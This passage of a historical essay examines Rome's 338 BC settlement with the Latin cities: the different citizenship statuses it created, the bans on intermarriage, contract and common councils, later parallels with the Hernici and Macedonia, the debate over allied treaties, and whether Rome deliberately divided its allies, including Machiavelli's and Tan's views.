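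Tibur and Praeneste do not fit neatly under either heading, and Tan calls them independent Latin allies. Polybius mentions that a Roman on trial for his life could go into exile in either city and be safe there. Both were within a day or so of Rome but were still legally foreign.

The allies' independence protected them less as Rome grew stronger. According to Coşkun, Roman magistrates began to behave like masters in formally self-governing Italian cities in the second century BC. A full citizen could appeal against such a magistrate, but an ally had no guaranteed right of appeal.

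### Moving from one status to another

A community could move up, though usually not quickly. In 188 BC the tribune Gaius Valerius Tappo proposed giving the vote to Formiae, Fundi and Arpinum. Four of his colleagues objected that the Senate had not approved it, but Livy reports that they gave way on learning that the decision belonged to the people. Formiae and Fundi joined the Aemilian tribe, and Arpinum joined the Cornelian. Arpinum had waited since 303 BC, and Fundi and Formiae for 150 years on Livy's dating, or about 140 if Oakley is right to put their first grant in 329.

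Mommsen thought these three were perhaps the last communities in the old Volscian country to gain the vote. Capua entered a tribe only after the Social War, according to Key to Umbria. Historians disagree about whether citizenship without the vote had otherwise disappeared by the 120s BC or lasted into the 80s.

The vote eventually led a few families to the highest offices. Arpinum produced Gaius Marius, who first became consul in 107 BC, and Cicero, who became consul in 63. In his speech for Plancius (translated on the website Attalus), Cicero jokes that anyone who meets a man from Arpinum will have to hear about Marius, and possibly about Cicero too. Tusculum, by contrast, had more families of consular rank than all the other municipia put together, and he says its people were so used to consuls that they no longer boasted even of Cato.

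Tusculum needed about sixty years to produce its first consul, Lucius Fulvius Curvus, who held the office in 322 BC. Tan thinks his election was controversial in Tusculum itself. The Roman writer Pliny the Elder claimed that Fulvius had been consul of the rebel Tusculans in the same year that he triumphed over them as consul of Rome. At about this time, Roman voters rejected a proposal to execute the men of Tusculum and enslave the women and children, but some Romans evidently still regarded these fellow citizens as enemies. A member of another Tusculan family, the Mamilii, became consul about sixty years after Fulvius.

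Individuals could improve their legal status sooner than their towns could, but their departure could leave their old neighbours with a heavier military burden. Latins could still use their right of migration to become Romans, though a later rule required a migrant to leave an adult son at home. Coşkun describes how some men got round this rule by selling their sons to a Roman who had promised to free them at once, because a freed slave became a citizen. In 177 BC the Senate banned the practice at the request of the Latin communities, which feared that they would run out of soldiers. The Samnites and Paeligni, two allied peoples, complained similarly that 4,000 families had left them for the Latin colony of Fregellae and that Rome still expected as many troops from them as before.

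### Was citizenship a prize or a penalty?

The gratitude that Livy reports is weak evidence that citizenship was a prize. In his account, the senators of Fundi protested their loyalty to a Roman consul in 330 BC and told him they were grateful for their citizenship. But he had an army with him and had just been ravaging the country, so they could hardly have said anything else. When the Senate debated the fate of Privernum the following year, one of the town's envoys said that its people deserved the punishment of those who assert their liberty. A consul who favoured mercy kept remarking that "Men whose first and last thought is their liberty deserve to become Romans." But becoming Roman meant that Privernum would no longer be an independent town.

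Cornell, whom Tan cites, compares the grant to Tusculum with what would have happened if Germany had made the French German citizens in 1941. The French would not have seen that as a kindness. Tan adds a German tax collector who comes every year to collect money for the German army. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Tusculans already shared a language, a festival and much of their private law with Rome. But it helps show that the burdens of citizenship came well before the rewards. The tax and the draft started almost at once and fell on every family with property, while the first consulship came two generations later and went to one man.

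The best evidence that ordinary people could do without Roman citizenship comes from 216 BC, more than a century after the settlement. After Hannibal's victory at Cannae, soldiers from Praeneste helped hold the town of Casilinum against him. They were so hungry that they chewed the leather of their shields, and about half of them died before the rest surrendered for a ransom. The Senate voted the survivors double pay and five years' exemption from service, and offered them Roman citizenship. According to *Livy's History of Rome*, they accepted the pay and the exemption but preferred to remain citizens of Praeneste.

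These few hundred men were about to go home as heroes, and their town put up a statue of their commander. Accepting citizenship would also have made them Romans without their neighbours. Their refusal therefore cannot prove how all of Latium felt in 338 BC. But in 306 BC three cities of the Hernici, a people east of Latium, also chose to keep their own laws rather than become Roman citizens, so most Latins in 338 were probably not eager for Roman citizenship.

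Local aristocrats had more to gain from citizenship. Capua's 1,600 horsemen received a yearly income with theirs, and Tan thinks it helped to pay for their cavalry horses. But the Romans guarded seats in the Senate, the most valuable part of citizenship. After many senators died at Cannae, Spurius Carvilius proposed giving citizenship and the empty seats to two senators from each Latin city. Livy describes a murmur of indignation. One senator, a Manlius, recalled his ancestor's threat to kill any Latin he saw in the Senate, and Fabius Maximus told everyone to forget that the proposal had been made. Rome thus refused Latin aristocrats the seats that might have made citizenship worth having, even though it was willing to give citizenship to common soldiers who did not want it.

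Roman citizenship became more attractive in the second century BC. Rome stopped levying tributum on its citizens after 167, once conquests abroad had filled the treasury, and the right of appeal became more valuable as magistrates grew more overbearing. Coşkun thinks that from the 120s men who held office in a Latin town automatically received Roman citizenship. At the end of the century Marius gave citizenship to two cohorts of allied soldiers from Camerinum. The grant broke the rules and caused outrage, to which Marius replied that he had not been able to hear the law over the noise of battle.

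Citizenship was therefore mostly a penalty for the communities that received it in 338 BC, though a milder one than losing their land or walls. It could be valuable to a rich family that was prepared to wait. By the time the Italians went to war in 91 BC, citizenship had become much more attractive.

### Did citizenship without the vote exist in 338 BC?

In 2007 the historian Henrik Mouritsen argued that Rome had no status of citizenship without the vote in the fourth century. Tan disagrees but reports several reasons for Mouritsen's doubts. The first is that a citizen had to belong to a tribe. In 169 BC the censor Gaius Claudius maintained that no censor could remove a man from all the tribes without a vote of the people, because this would take away his citizenship and freedom. If that was an old principle, the Campanians, who had no tribe, could not have been citizens.

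Mouritsen also thinks that the communities with this supposed status had too little in common. Anagnia, a Hernican town, had different rights from the others, for instance. And the historian Adrian Sherwin-White, who did believe in the status, found it hard to distinguish from Latin status, which also included rights of intermarriage and contract with Romans. Mouritsen suggests that people invented the term in the second century BC, when Romans and allies were arguing about whether allies should take part in Roman politics, and that Livy and other writers then applied it to the distant past.

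Tan answers with two main texts. The poet Ennius, who died in 169 BC, wrote that "the Campani were then made Roman citizens." Festus wrote in his dictionary that the people of Cumae, Acerrae and Atella were citizens from the beginning but could not hold office. Tan adds that Claudius was arguing in a political dispute 170 years after the settlement, and that his colleague's response is lost in a gap in Livy's text. Tan also cites a Roman law that bars convicted men from voting, and a passage in which the geographer Strabo describes people who received citizenship without joining the citizen rolls.

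These texts are not equally strong evidence. The line of Ennius is early, but it survives without its context. It does not mention voting, and Mouritsen is right that nobody can tell which year "then" refers to. The line might even be about the Capuan horsemen of 340. Festus is much more explicit, but he wrote some five centuries after the events and relied on earlier scholars whose sources are unknown. The law and the passage in Strabo show that Romans could imagine a citizen without a vote, which weakens the argument from the tribes, but neither is evidence for Campania in 338.

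Tan explains the variety by arguing that taxes and soldiers defined the status. If every such community paid tax and sent men to the legions, its other rights could vary without confusion, and the tax would also set it apart from a Latin one. The argument is neat but partly circular, because one of Tan's main reasons for believing in the tax is that it would explain why Rome needed the status at all.

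Two other pieces of evidence seem stronger. In his figures for Rome's available manpower in 225 BC, Polybius counts Romans and Campanians together, apart from the allies. Livy says the law of 188 BC gave the people of Fundi, Formiae and Arpinum the vote because they were already citizens without it. He names the tribune and the tribes and gives the opponents' objection, so his report probably goes back to a good record. Together, these make it likely that citizenship without the vote existed before the second-century debates in which Mouritsen thinks people invented it. They cannot show that it existed in 338, although there is no obvious later occasion for creating it.

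Most of the graded scheme would survive even if Mouritsen were right. His argument concerns Capua, Cumae, Suessula, Fundi, Formiae and similar towns, nearly all of them outside Latium. The people of Lanuvium, Aricia, Nomentum and Pedum would still be full citizens, and Tibur and Praeneste would still be allies, though Velitrae, whose status is uncertain anyway, might be affected. The Campanian towns would become allies with unusual privileges, and Tan's table would lose the row with the question marks. Afzelius's estimate of the citizen population would have to come down considerably, and Rome would have had fewer taxpayers and more allies than historians usually suppose. The people of Fundi would also have gone straight from allies to full citizens in 188 BC.

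## How were the cities tied to Rome and cut off from one another?

Livy says in a single sentence that in 338 BC the other Latin cities lost the rights to intermarry, make contracts and hold common councils with one another. He does not name these cities, explain who would enforce the three bans or mention when they ended. Historians have had to infer the rest from the map and from what Rome later did to other peoples.

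Monica Chiabà, in a chapter of Cifarelli, Gatti and Palombi's *Oltre "Roma medio repubblicana"* (2019), thinks the bans applied mainly to the seven surviving old Latin colonies: Signia, Norba, Ardea, Circeii and Setia in Latium, and Sutrium and Nepet in southern Etruria. On her reading, Tibur and Praeneste may have kept all three rights with each other, because Livy deals with them just before turning to "the rest". Key to Umbria instead applies the bans to every Latin city that Rome had not absorbed. Livy's word order favours Chiabà. But her reading would spare Rome's two strongest Latin opponents and punish Ardea, which had probably stayed neutral, given that the Antiates raided its land in 340. Either way, the bans directly affected only about ten towns.

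### What the bans took away

The ban on common councils ended the meetings where the Latins had made joint decisions. Annius had put his case at one in 340 before he went to Rome. After 338 a town with a grievance had to send envoys to each of its neighbours separately. Norba might promise help if Setia joined, but Setia might be waiting to hear from Circeii, and they could no longer hold a vote that committed them all.

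Under the ban on intermarriage, a man from Setia could live with a woman from Norba but could not validly marry her. In Roman law, the children of such a couple took their mother's citizenship and were not their father's legal heirs. Latin law is much less well known but was probably similar. The ban mattered mainly to landowning families, who had used marriage to build up property and careers across city boundaries and could no longer safely pass on an estate through such a union. Within two or three generations, the leading men of Setia would have had fewer cousins at Norba.

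The 1912 translation of Livy misleadingly calls the right of contract "free trade". A farmer could presumably still drive his cattle to a neighbouring market and sell them on the spot, but he could no longer own land in the next town's territory or sue there over a contract. A man from Setia who lent money at Norba after 338 could apparently no longer get the quick local judgment that the treaty of 493 had provided for. He would also have had less reason to care whether Norba went to war, since he would have had no farm nearby for an enemy to burn.

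The cities probably kept these rights with Rome. Mommsen gives the example of a citizen of Sutrium, who could own land outright in Rome but not in Praeneste, and could have legitimate children with a Roman wife but not with a wife from Tibur. Because the grants of citizenship had made the people of Lanuvium and Aricia Romans, a Setian could presumably marry a woman from Lanuvium but not one from Norba, a few hills away. An ambitious family in Setia would have done better to look to Rome for land and sons-in-law. This is an inference from the legal rules, and no ancient writer describes a family that changed its plans because of them.

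Mommsen thought that Rome had already begun to isolate newer Latin towns in this way, starting with those that received Latin rights after 384 BC. If so, the Senate in 338 was extending an existing practice. But Livy's verb means "took away", which suggests that the cities had shared these rights until then.

### Different terms, different interests

The unequal terms gave the towns different things to complain about. Lanuvium's farmers now paid tributum, while Setia had to pay its own soldiers. Tibur had lost land and presumably wanted it back. At Velitrae, the new settlers farmed the exiled senators' land and would have lost it if the exiles had returned. These people might all have resented Rome, but it is hard to think of one demand that would have satisfied them all. The historians Filippo Càssola and Luigi Labruna, whom Chiabà cites, thought that the Latins' different legal positions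 helped keep them divided.

Rome also offered its allies protection from one another. Devereaux explains in *How to Roman Republic 101, Addenda* that Rome usually entered a region by helping a weaker community against a stronger one, and then made allies of both. From then on it guaranteed each one's territory. A small town that feared a larger neighbour had a reason to stay allied with Rome, even if it disliked sending troops.

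The allies shared in the profits of war too. Devereaux notes that they normally had no Roman garrison and received the same plunder per soldier as Roman citizens did. Rome also fed their troops for free. When the consul Gaius Claudius gave the allied soldiers only half the usual sum in 177 BC, they followed his triumphal chariot in silence instead of singing the customary rude songs. Their protest suggests they normally expected equal treatment. Most of this evidence comes from the third and second centuries, so it is a better guide to how the alliance worked once Rome was winning large wars than to what the Latins felt in the 330s.

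### Land, colonies and roads

Chiabà describes the new citizen towns as a belt around Rome's older territory, running from Lanuvium and Aricia through Tusculum and Pedum to Nomentum. (Lavinium may belong at its southern end, but historians disagree about whether Rome absorbed it in 338 or left it independent until the Social War.) The belt gave Rome control of the hills around the Alban Mount, which had been the centre of the old association.

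Pedum's position mattered most to Tibur and Praeneste because the town lay between them and was now Roman. Most of the land around the two cities was also Roman. Farther south, the voting districts Rome created in 332 joined its outlying land in the Pomptine plain to the rest of its territory.

Geography separated some of the old colonies much less. Norba and Setia stood on the same range of hills, an easy day's walk apart. If their leaders stopped cooperating, it was probably because of the legal bans and their fear of Rome.

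From 334 onward, Rome founded Latin colonies that put additional loyal towns between its possible enemies. The first, Cales, stood between Rome and Capua. Fregellae followed in 328, Suessa Aurunca in 313 and Sora in 303. Lily Ross Taylor, quoted in Key to Umbria, observed that Fregellae protected the Oufentina and Cales the Falerna, the two citizen districts that Rome created in 318. The colonists farmed land that Rome had usually taken from people nearby, so they could expect little friendship from the previous owners and needed Roman support.

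Roads made it easier for Rome to reach these places. In 312 BC the censor Appius Claudius began the Appian Way, which ran from Rome to Capua. Livy records that the censors of 306 also built roads through the countryside at public expense. The Appian Way passed through Aricia, Tarracina, Fundi and Formiae, and their people could use it to visit each other, so it is only partly true that such roads tied each town to Rome and not to its neighbours. The road's main military advantage to Rome was that an army could now reach a rebellious town before distant helpers did.

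### The festival survived

The Latin Festival continued on the Alban Mount under the Roman consuls. In 54 BC Cicero remarked that Labicum, Gabii and Bovillae could hardly find anyone to represent them there, so even decayed towns were apparently still expected to send someone nearly three centuries after the settlement.

Rome had good reasons to keep the festival. It honoured a god whom the Romans shared with the other Latins, and abolishing it might have seemed dangerous as well as insulting. But the sacrifice was no longer connected to a council that could declare war or appoint a general. The ban on councils can hardly have stopped the delegates from talking privately at the festival.

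### The Hernici in 306 BC

Rome used two of the three bans again a generation later, against the Hernici, a people east of Latium. They had a treaty with Rome much like the Latins' treaty of 493 and had stayed out of the Latin War. But near the end of Rome's second war with the Samnites, the Roman commander Fabius captured a Samnite camp and found Hernican soldiers in it. He sent them to Rome, and the Senate handed those who had fought against Rome to the Latin towns to guard.

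According to Key to Umbria, this offended the Hernici so much that Anagnia, their leading town, called a meeting of all their communities. Every town except Aletrium, Ferentinum and Verulae voted for war. The consul Quintus Marcius Tremulus defeated them and celebrated a triumph in 306 BC.

Livy describes two sets of terms. Aletrium, Ferentinum and Verulae got their own laws back, because they preferred them to Roman citizenship, and could intermarry with each other. Anagnia and the other rebels received citizenship without the vote, lost their councils and the right of intermarriage, and could have magistrates only to look after religious rites. The 1912 translation renders *concilia* as "municipal self-government", but Livy uses the same word for the common councils of the Latins.

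The Hernican case is clearer than the Latin one because Livy connects the terms to what each town had done. The Hernici had just used a common council to start a war, and Rome then took councils away from the towns that had voted for war. Livy gives no reason for the bans of 338, and some of the cities affected had no recorded part in the war.

Historians have disagreed about whether the three loyal towns could still hold councils. Barthold Niebuhr thought they probably could not (*Relations between Rome and the Nations bordering on Samnium after the Peace*, a chapter of his nineteenth-century Roman history, reissued in 2011). Mommsen thought they could, and called the result a shadow of the old Hernican league. In Niebuhr's favor, Livy leaves councils out of his list of what the loyal towns received. In Mommsen's favor, Livy mentions the loss of councils only for the rebels. Neither argument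 is strong, and the question may not have mattered much, because a council of three small towns without Anagnia could not have threatened Rome.

Anagnia and the other rebel towns also lost the right to intermarry just as they all became Roman citizens of some kind, which is strange because Roman citizens could normally marry one another. Rome may have granted the status without this right, or Livy may have simplified a more complicated arrangement. The passage could reasonably support Henrik Mouritsen's doubt that citizenship without the vote existed this early.

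Rome used other measures besides bans. In 303 BC it took a third of the land of Frusino, a nearby town, for stirring up the Hernici, and had the ringleaders beaten and beheaded. Anagnia may have suffered more from losing its working magistrates than from either ban, since the town could no longer run its own affairs. Something similar had happened at Antium, where the people outside the Roman colony complained in 317 BC that they had no fixed laws or magistrates. The Senate sent the colony's patrons to draw up rules for them. The historian Arnold Toynbee, whom Chiabà cites, thought Rome had deliberately left the Antiates in this position as a punishment.

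### Macedonia in 167 BC

Rome made its most elaborate later use of the bans after defeating Perseus, the last king of Macedonia. In 167 BC the Roman general Lucius Aemilius Paullus announced that the country would become four separate regions, with capitals at Amphipolis, Thessalonica, Pella and Pelagonia. Each would have its own council, collect its own tribute and elect its own magistrates every year. Nobody could marry, or own land or buildings, across a regional border. Livy says the Macedonians compared their country to an animal torn into parts that each needed the others.

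Rome's division of Macedonia in 167 BC looks very much like the Latin settlement, but Macedonia had been united under one ruler, and Rome drew the new borders itself. The division also came 171 years later, so it is weak evidence for whether the Senate of 338 meant to divide the Latins. It did not last long. In 149 BC Andriscus, who claimed to be a son of Perseus, took control of the country and defeated a Roman army. Rome beat him the next year and then made Macedonia a province under a Roman governor.

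### How long did the Latin bans last?

No surviving source records the end of the Latin bans. The best clue is Livy's remark that the three loyal towns were the only Hernici allowed to intermarry "for a considerable period", which implies that the others eventually regained the right. Rome may have relaxed the Latin bans in the same way, either by a formal decision or by no longer enforcing them.

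By the late third century the Latin colonies could at least coordinate a refusal. Ardea, Nepet, Sutrium, Circeii and Setia, five of the seven cities on Chiabà's list, were among the twelve colonies that told Rome in 209 BC that they had nothing more to give. The other two, Signia and Norba, kept supplying troops. The delegates may have just talked while they were in Rome together, but if the ban on councils was still in force, it did not stop them from coordinating. The Latins also complained jointly about migration in 177 BC.

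Enforcement must have been difficult, since Rome, as Devereaux stresses, kept no officials in its allies' towns to watch over them. Rome would have had little trouble noticing a large assembly at the spring of Ferentina, but it could easily have missed a dinner at a magistrate's house.

Even without Roman officials, people could have enforced the bans on marriage and contract against their own neighbours for private gain, provided that local courts respected the bans. A man at Norba who wanted his dead brother's farm could argue that his brother's marriage to a Setian was invalid, and a debtor could argue the same about his contract with a Setian lender. No such case is recorded, however, and a local court might well have ignored a Roman decree that its own leading families disliked.

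The bans were probably most effective in the first decades, when the Latins had just lost a war and many of their towns had recently held Roman garrisons. Rome also needed the bans most in those years. By the time the evidence improves, Latin colonies stretched across Italy, and there is no good sign that anyone still prevented citizens of different colonies from marrying.

### Did every ally have its own treaty?

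Textbooks often describe Roman Italy after 338 BC as a set of separate treaties, each binding one ally to Rome. Oakley describes the remaining Latins this way, and Mommsen assumed the same of the non-Latin allies. He thought that Neapolis, Nola, Rhegium and Heraclea kept their old treaty rights after the war with Hannibal, while most of the others had to accept worse terms because they had changed sides.

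Historians know of far fewer treaties than Rome would have needed to bind each ally separately. Rome eventually had perhaps 150 allied communities in Italy, but the text of their treaties has not survived in any case. *Roman Treaties with Communities of Citizens* (Baronowski 1988) collects several of the known cases. *Foederatae Civitates, Foederati, Socii*, an entry in an old classical dictionary, names two treaties that put the ally on an equal footing with Rome. Morelli (2024) examines the agreements with the peoples of the Abruzzi, the mountainous region east of Rome. The table lists the main examples.

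| Community | Date | Evidence or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lavinium | Renewed in 340 BC | Livy, and an inscription of the first century AD |
| Tibur and Praeneste | In force in the second century BC | Polybius for both; Cicero for Tibur |
| Neapolis | Probably 326 BC | Polybius and Livy |
| Marsi, Paeligni, Marrucini and Frentani | 304 BC | Livy |
| Vestini | 302 BC | Livy |
| Camerinum | Probably late fourth century BC | Equal terms |
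| Heraclea | Probably about 278 BC | Equal terms |
| Tarquinii | Uncertain | Listed by Baronowski |
| Aricia and Capena | Uncertain | Later sources call each a municipium with a treaty |

This list is incomplete, but even a fuller one would cover only a minority of the allies. The last row also shows that a treaty was a poor guide to a town's status. Aricia had been part of the Roman citizen body since 338, yet Cicero still described it as having treaty rights. Baronowski points out that Rome had treaties with Latin allies, with towns of full or partial citizens, and with allies outside both groups.

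Rome made some of its treaties with whole peoples, such as the Marsi and Paeligni, who each had several towns. Morelli argues that the agreements of 304 and 302 were largely voluntary. He points to an inscription naming a man called Caso Cantovios, and to Oblacus, a Frentanian who fought heroically in the Roman army against King Pyrrhus at Heraclea in 280 BC. This is decent evidence that relations later became friendly, but weaker evidence about 304, because Livy says that these peoples asked for peace after seeing Rome destroy their neighbours, the Aequi. They may have chosen to negotiate, but they knew that Rome could do the same to them.

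John Rich challenges the standard view in *Treaties, allies and the Roman conquest of Italy*, arguing that many allies outside the colonies had no treaty and that Rome held them through surrender or informal ties. A community that surrendered gave Rome its people, land and laws. Rome could then hand them back and tell the community to send soldiers, without either side having to swear an oath. Rich is surely right that this matters for how historians understand both the conquest and the structure of Roman power, because an ally without a treaty had no sworn terms to appeal to if Rome asked for more men than before.

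Devereaux, by contrast, is inclined to think that most allies had written treaties, though he admits that the evidence is unclear. He reasons that Rome usually made them in better-documented periods, and that ancient writers believed the treaty of 493 was a written text. But the better-documented periods offer little support for this view. In the Greek East, modern historians count only about nine Roman treaties of alliance before the last decades of the Republic, and Rome had many friends there without one.

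Polybius's remark about safe places of exile also slightly supports Rich's view. Besides Tibur and Praeneste, he mentions Neapolis "and the other cities" with which Rome had sworn agreements. If every ally had such an agreement, he could have written "the allies". He was not trying to define their legal status, though, so this argument may read too much into one phrase.

The evidence for treaties is stronger for the Latins than for the other allies. Discussing how Latins became citizens, Cicero calls them "the Latins, that is, the treaty peoples", but it is still unclear which treaty he had in mind. Chiabà suggests that, for Tibur and Praeneste, Rome may have kept the treaty of 493 in force, renewed it on new terms, or made a new treaty with each city. If the old treaty survived, the Latins would still have shared it, but without the council through which they could defend it together. Chiabà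 thinks Rome probably made a separate agreement with each of the old colonies, since the bans had changed their position so much, but no ancient source describes one.

### How Rome called up the allies

Rome could raise troops without settling these legal questions, because the *formula togatorum* (roughly "the list of those who wear the toga") governed what the allies owed. Devereaux describes how the call-up worked in the later period, for which the sources are fuller. While officers enrolled Roman citizens, the consuls met representatives of the allies on the Capitol, told them how many men each community had to send, and named a place and time for the army to assemble. The representatives then went home and organised recruitment, and each community chose a commander and a paymaster for its contingent.

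Historians do not know what the *formula togatorum*, Rome's list of allies, contained. It may have recorded how many men each ally had, set a fixed number for it to send, or given a ratio to the number of Romans under arms. But a Roman land law of 111 BC defines the Latins and allies as those from whom Rome customarily demanded soldiers in Italy under the *formula*. The definition does not mention treaties, so in practice an ally seems to have been a community on the list.

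Kent (2012), in *Reconsidering socii in Roman Armies before the Punic Wars*, doubts that even the list explains most of the recruitment. He argues that historians have relied too much on formal obligations and on Polybius's figures for 225 BC. In his view, powerful men raised many of the troops through personal connections, and the Italians were already used to fighting alongside their neighbours. He notes that ancient writers often describe allied troops as willing and rarely mention coercion.

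Kent cites Numerius Decimius, a Samnite who brought 8,500 men to help the Roman dictator Fabius in 217 BC. Kent thinks he raised them through his social standing and came to help Fabius personally. But Livy says Decimius brought them on the dictator's orders, which sounds at least partly official. Kent also cites Marius, who in 107 BC recruited Italians he knew from earlier campaigns. The historian Sallust presents these men as an addition to the other allied forces, so we can learn little from them about the ordinary levy.

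Kent is probably right about how recruitment worked inside a community. A consul could demand 500 men from an allied town, but a local landowner was better placed to persuade them to leave their farms. Local persuasion does not explain why the town had to meet the consul's demand, however. The complaints of 209 and 177 BC show that communities felt obliged to supply men and could not always find enough volunteers to do so.

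The system can be called "bilateral" in a practical sense, because each ally received its own demand for troops, sent its own contingent and took its complaints to the Senate, and Rome recognised no allied council that could negotiate for all of them. The word does not mean that every ally had a written treaty, or that Rome always dealt with single towns. No surviving source suggests that Rome tried to separate the towns of the Marsi or the Paeligni from one another.

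## Did Rome mean to divide its allies?

The settlement kept most of Rome's Latin allies apart, but the senators may not have designed it to do so. None of them left an account of his reasons. In Livy's version of the debate, Camillus wanted a lasting peace and the leading senators wanted to judge each city on its merits, and Rome could have done both without isolating anyone. Historians therefore infer the motive from the settlement's terms. Their four main explanations are deliberate division, a way to raise money and soldiers, a bargain between leading families, and improvisation.

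### The case for deliberate division

The ban on common councils is the best evidence that Rome meant to divide the Latins. Rome had other reasons to confiscate land, which gave farms to poor Romans, and to add citizens, who paid tax, but banning meetings helped Rome only if the meetings were dangerous. The senators had good reason to think they were. According to Livy, the Latin leaders held repeated councils before the war, supposedly to prepare for fighting the Samnites, and used them to plan the revolt in secret. Rome found out when some Latins who had friends there let the plan slip.

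The bans on intermarriage and contracts between the cities look more like an attempt to separate them than a simple punishment. The cities probably kept both rights with Rome, and a Senate that only wanted to hurt them could have taken those away too. Livy never says they kept their rights with Rome, though, so this argument rests on an inference.

Rome's later conduct also supports this view. In 306 BC it banned the rebel Hernici from holding councils and intermarrying. When it split Macedonia into four in 167, it also refused the country a single council. Livy says the Senate feared that some flatterer of the crowd would turn the Macedonians' new freedom into disorder. This is probably the closest he comes to explaining such a ban, but he is describing a fear of demagogues among senators who lived several generations after Camillus.

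Mommsen treated the isolation of Latin towns as a Roman policy that was already several decades old in 338. Càssola and Labruna's point about the cities' different legal positions concerns effects, not motives. Popular accounts go further. Imperium Romanum's *Divide and conquer* describes a method of constantly inciting conflicts in conquered territory and then mediating, and gives the conquest of Italy as a great example. In Livy's chapter on the settlement, Rome never sets one Latin city against another. Rome also guaranteed its allies' borders, which gave it a reason to stop them from fighting.

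Deliberate division is a poor explanation for the grants of citizenship. Lanuvium, Aricia, Nomentum and Pedum all joined one citizen body, so their people could marry each other, own land in each other's territory and vote in the same assembly. Keeping them as allies under the three bans would have divided them much more effectively. Absorbing the nearest cities did remove them from any future league, but calling that "division" stretches the word to cover almost any way of weakening an opponent.

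Velitrae also fits this view poorly. Rome exiled its senators and pulled down its walls, which left the town unable to revolt whether or not it had allies elsewhere.

### Where the maxim comes from

No surviving ancient Roman author uses the phrase "divide et impera" ("divide and rule"), but ancient writers did describe the practice. Josephus, a Jewish historian of the first century AD, records that the Roman governor Aulus Gabinius split the Jewish nation into five councils. Strabo explains that the Achaean League in Greece gradually dissolved because the Romans treated its member states differently, wishing to preserve some and destroy others. His explanation is quite close to a modern account of 338 BC, but he was describing a different league and wrote more than three centuries after the Latin one ended.

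Mushchinina's Russian conference paper *On the Sources and Semantics of the Political Rule divide et impera* (2022) concludes that the slogan has no indisputable author. She also links it to the way Roman augurs interpreted signs from the gods, though dividing up a question is different from advising a ruler to divide his subjects. Later tradition credited the phrase to Philip II of Macedon, who was king during the Latin War. Brewminate's *divide et impera a history of divide and rule* notes that the Italian satirist Traiano Boccalini, who died in 1613, cited it as a common principle of politics. By the late eighteenth century it was familiar enough for James Madison to call it "the reprobated axiom of tyranny" and for Immanuel Kant to list it among the maxims of dishonest politicians.

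Brewer's dictionary of phrases, which he revised in 1895, misleadingly calls "divide and govern" a maxim of Machiavelli. In *The Art of War* Machiavelli advised generals to split an enemy's forces. But in *The Prince* he criticised the Florentines for holding the subject city of Pistoia through its factions, because when an enemy reaches a divided city, the weaker faction joins him and the city falls quickly.

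### What Machiavelli made of the settlement

Machiavelli discussed Rome's treatment of the Latins at length in his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, but did not explain it as divide and rule.

In chapter 4 of the second book he compares three ways for a republic to expand. It can join a league of equals, as the Etruscans and the Swiss did. It can take allies but keep the command, the seat of government and the title of leader for itself, as Rome did. Or it can rule other cities directly, as Athens and Sparta did. He considers this third way useless, because a city that holds others by force needs a large army and has no partners to help fill it. He ranks leagues second. Their members have separate governments and decide slowly, and they have little desire for conquests that they must share among many. He thinks a league stops growing at about twelve or fourteen members.

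In his view, Rome's method worked because the allies did not see where it was leading. They lived with Rome almost as equals and helped it to conquer kingdoms abroad. The conquered peoples recognised only Rome as their master, so the allies eventually found themselves surrounded by Roman subjects. They had enslaved themselves "by their own efforts, and with their own blood." This theory depends on who controls the gains from joint conquests, so it would hold even if the allies could meet whenever they liked. It also fits the second century BC much better than 338, when Rome had no provinces.

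In chapter 13, Machiavelli argues that states rise from small beginnings by fraud more than by force. His Roman example is the old treaty with the Latins, under which Rome called them companions but treated them as servants. He thought the Latins realised this only after Rome had beaten the Samnites and become famous. As proof, he cites the speech in which Annius tells the Latin council that they are enduring slavery under the shadow of an equal treaty. But Livy or an earlier Roman historian probably composed that speech, so it is weak evidence for what the Latins thought.

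Chapter 23 deals with the terms themselves. Machiavelli quotes Camillus and praises the Senate for avoiding a middle way. He reasons that a government can make itself safe either by treating its subjects so well that they have no reason to want a change, or by removing all their means of doing harm. The Senate could choose between these for each city because it examined the cities one at a time. Machiavelli contrasts this with Florence's treatment of Arezzo after the city revolted in 1502. Florence exiled some citizens, fined others and stripped them of their offices, but left the city standing. Arezzo then had both a grievance and the means to act on it.

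Machiavelli's rule that a conqueror should choose either kindness or destruction fits Rome's treatment of Lanuvium and Velitrae well. But Tibur and Praeneste lost land and kept their walls, laws and soldiers, much like Arezzo under Florence. The other Latin allies were also treated in a way that fell between the two, since they kept their self-government but were banned from exercising their rights with one another, and his rule doesn't account for those bans.

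In chapter 2, Machiavelli did describe something like Rome's separate ties with each ally, but he was writing about a tyrant. The tyrant keeps his state divided, so that each town and province recognises him alone as master, because he fears that his own city will grow too strong. Machiavelli thought a republic like Rome had the opposite interest.

### Money and soldiers

James Tan's chapter in Armstrong and Fronda starts from the cost of war. Once Rome began paying its soldiers, it needed taxpayers as well as recruits. After capturing Veii in 396 BC, it brought the city's land under its own property tax by giving the land to Roman farmers or making some of the inhabitants citizens, when it could have left the city in place and demanded a yearly payment. Tusculum became Roman about 381, when Romans were struggling with debt, and a few years later the tax for a new city wall made the problem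 worse. Tan concludes that by the 330s citizenship was Rome's preferred way to get both men and money from a defeated neighbour. He thinks Rome devised or adapted the other statuses for places where its levy and tax would not work.

The *tribuni aerarii*, who collected this tax locally and paid the troops, also became powerful. *The Long Shadow of Tributum in the Long Fourth Century* (2023) argues that they soon learned to use their control of the system to force political concessions. If so, the patricians in the Senate already knew what an organised group could demand when the army depended on it. They could easily have applied this lesson to the Latins, but nobody can show that they did.

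Tan's argument depends on whether a community would pay more in tax than its soldiers cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier's yearly pay equals the tax of ten property owners. A town with 1,100 property owners breaks even if 100 of them serve and the other 1,000 stay home and pay tax. If 200 serve, Rome needs the tax of 2,000 property owners to pay them, but the town has only 900 left. Rome would spend less by making such a town an ally, because allies paid their own soldiers.

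Tan tests this by describing the ideal member of each group. The ideal ally would have excellent infantry and little land that Rome could easily assess, like the Samnites, who kept herds on mountain pastures. The ideal community of citizens without the vote would be rich but have unremarkable infantry, like Capua. Making Capua an ordinary ally, which Tan calls absurd, would have given Rome the city's foot soldiers but not its wealth.

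This explains the grants to Lanuvium, Aricia, Nomentum and Pedum better than deliberate division does. The four towns were close to Rome and spoke Latin, and Rome could fit them into its voting districts and tax them. It also explains why Rome wanted more from Campania than an alliance.

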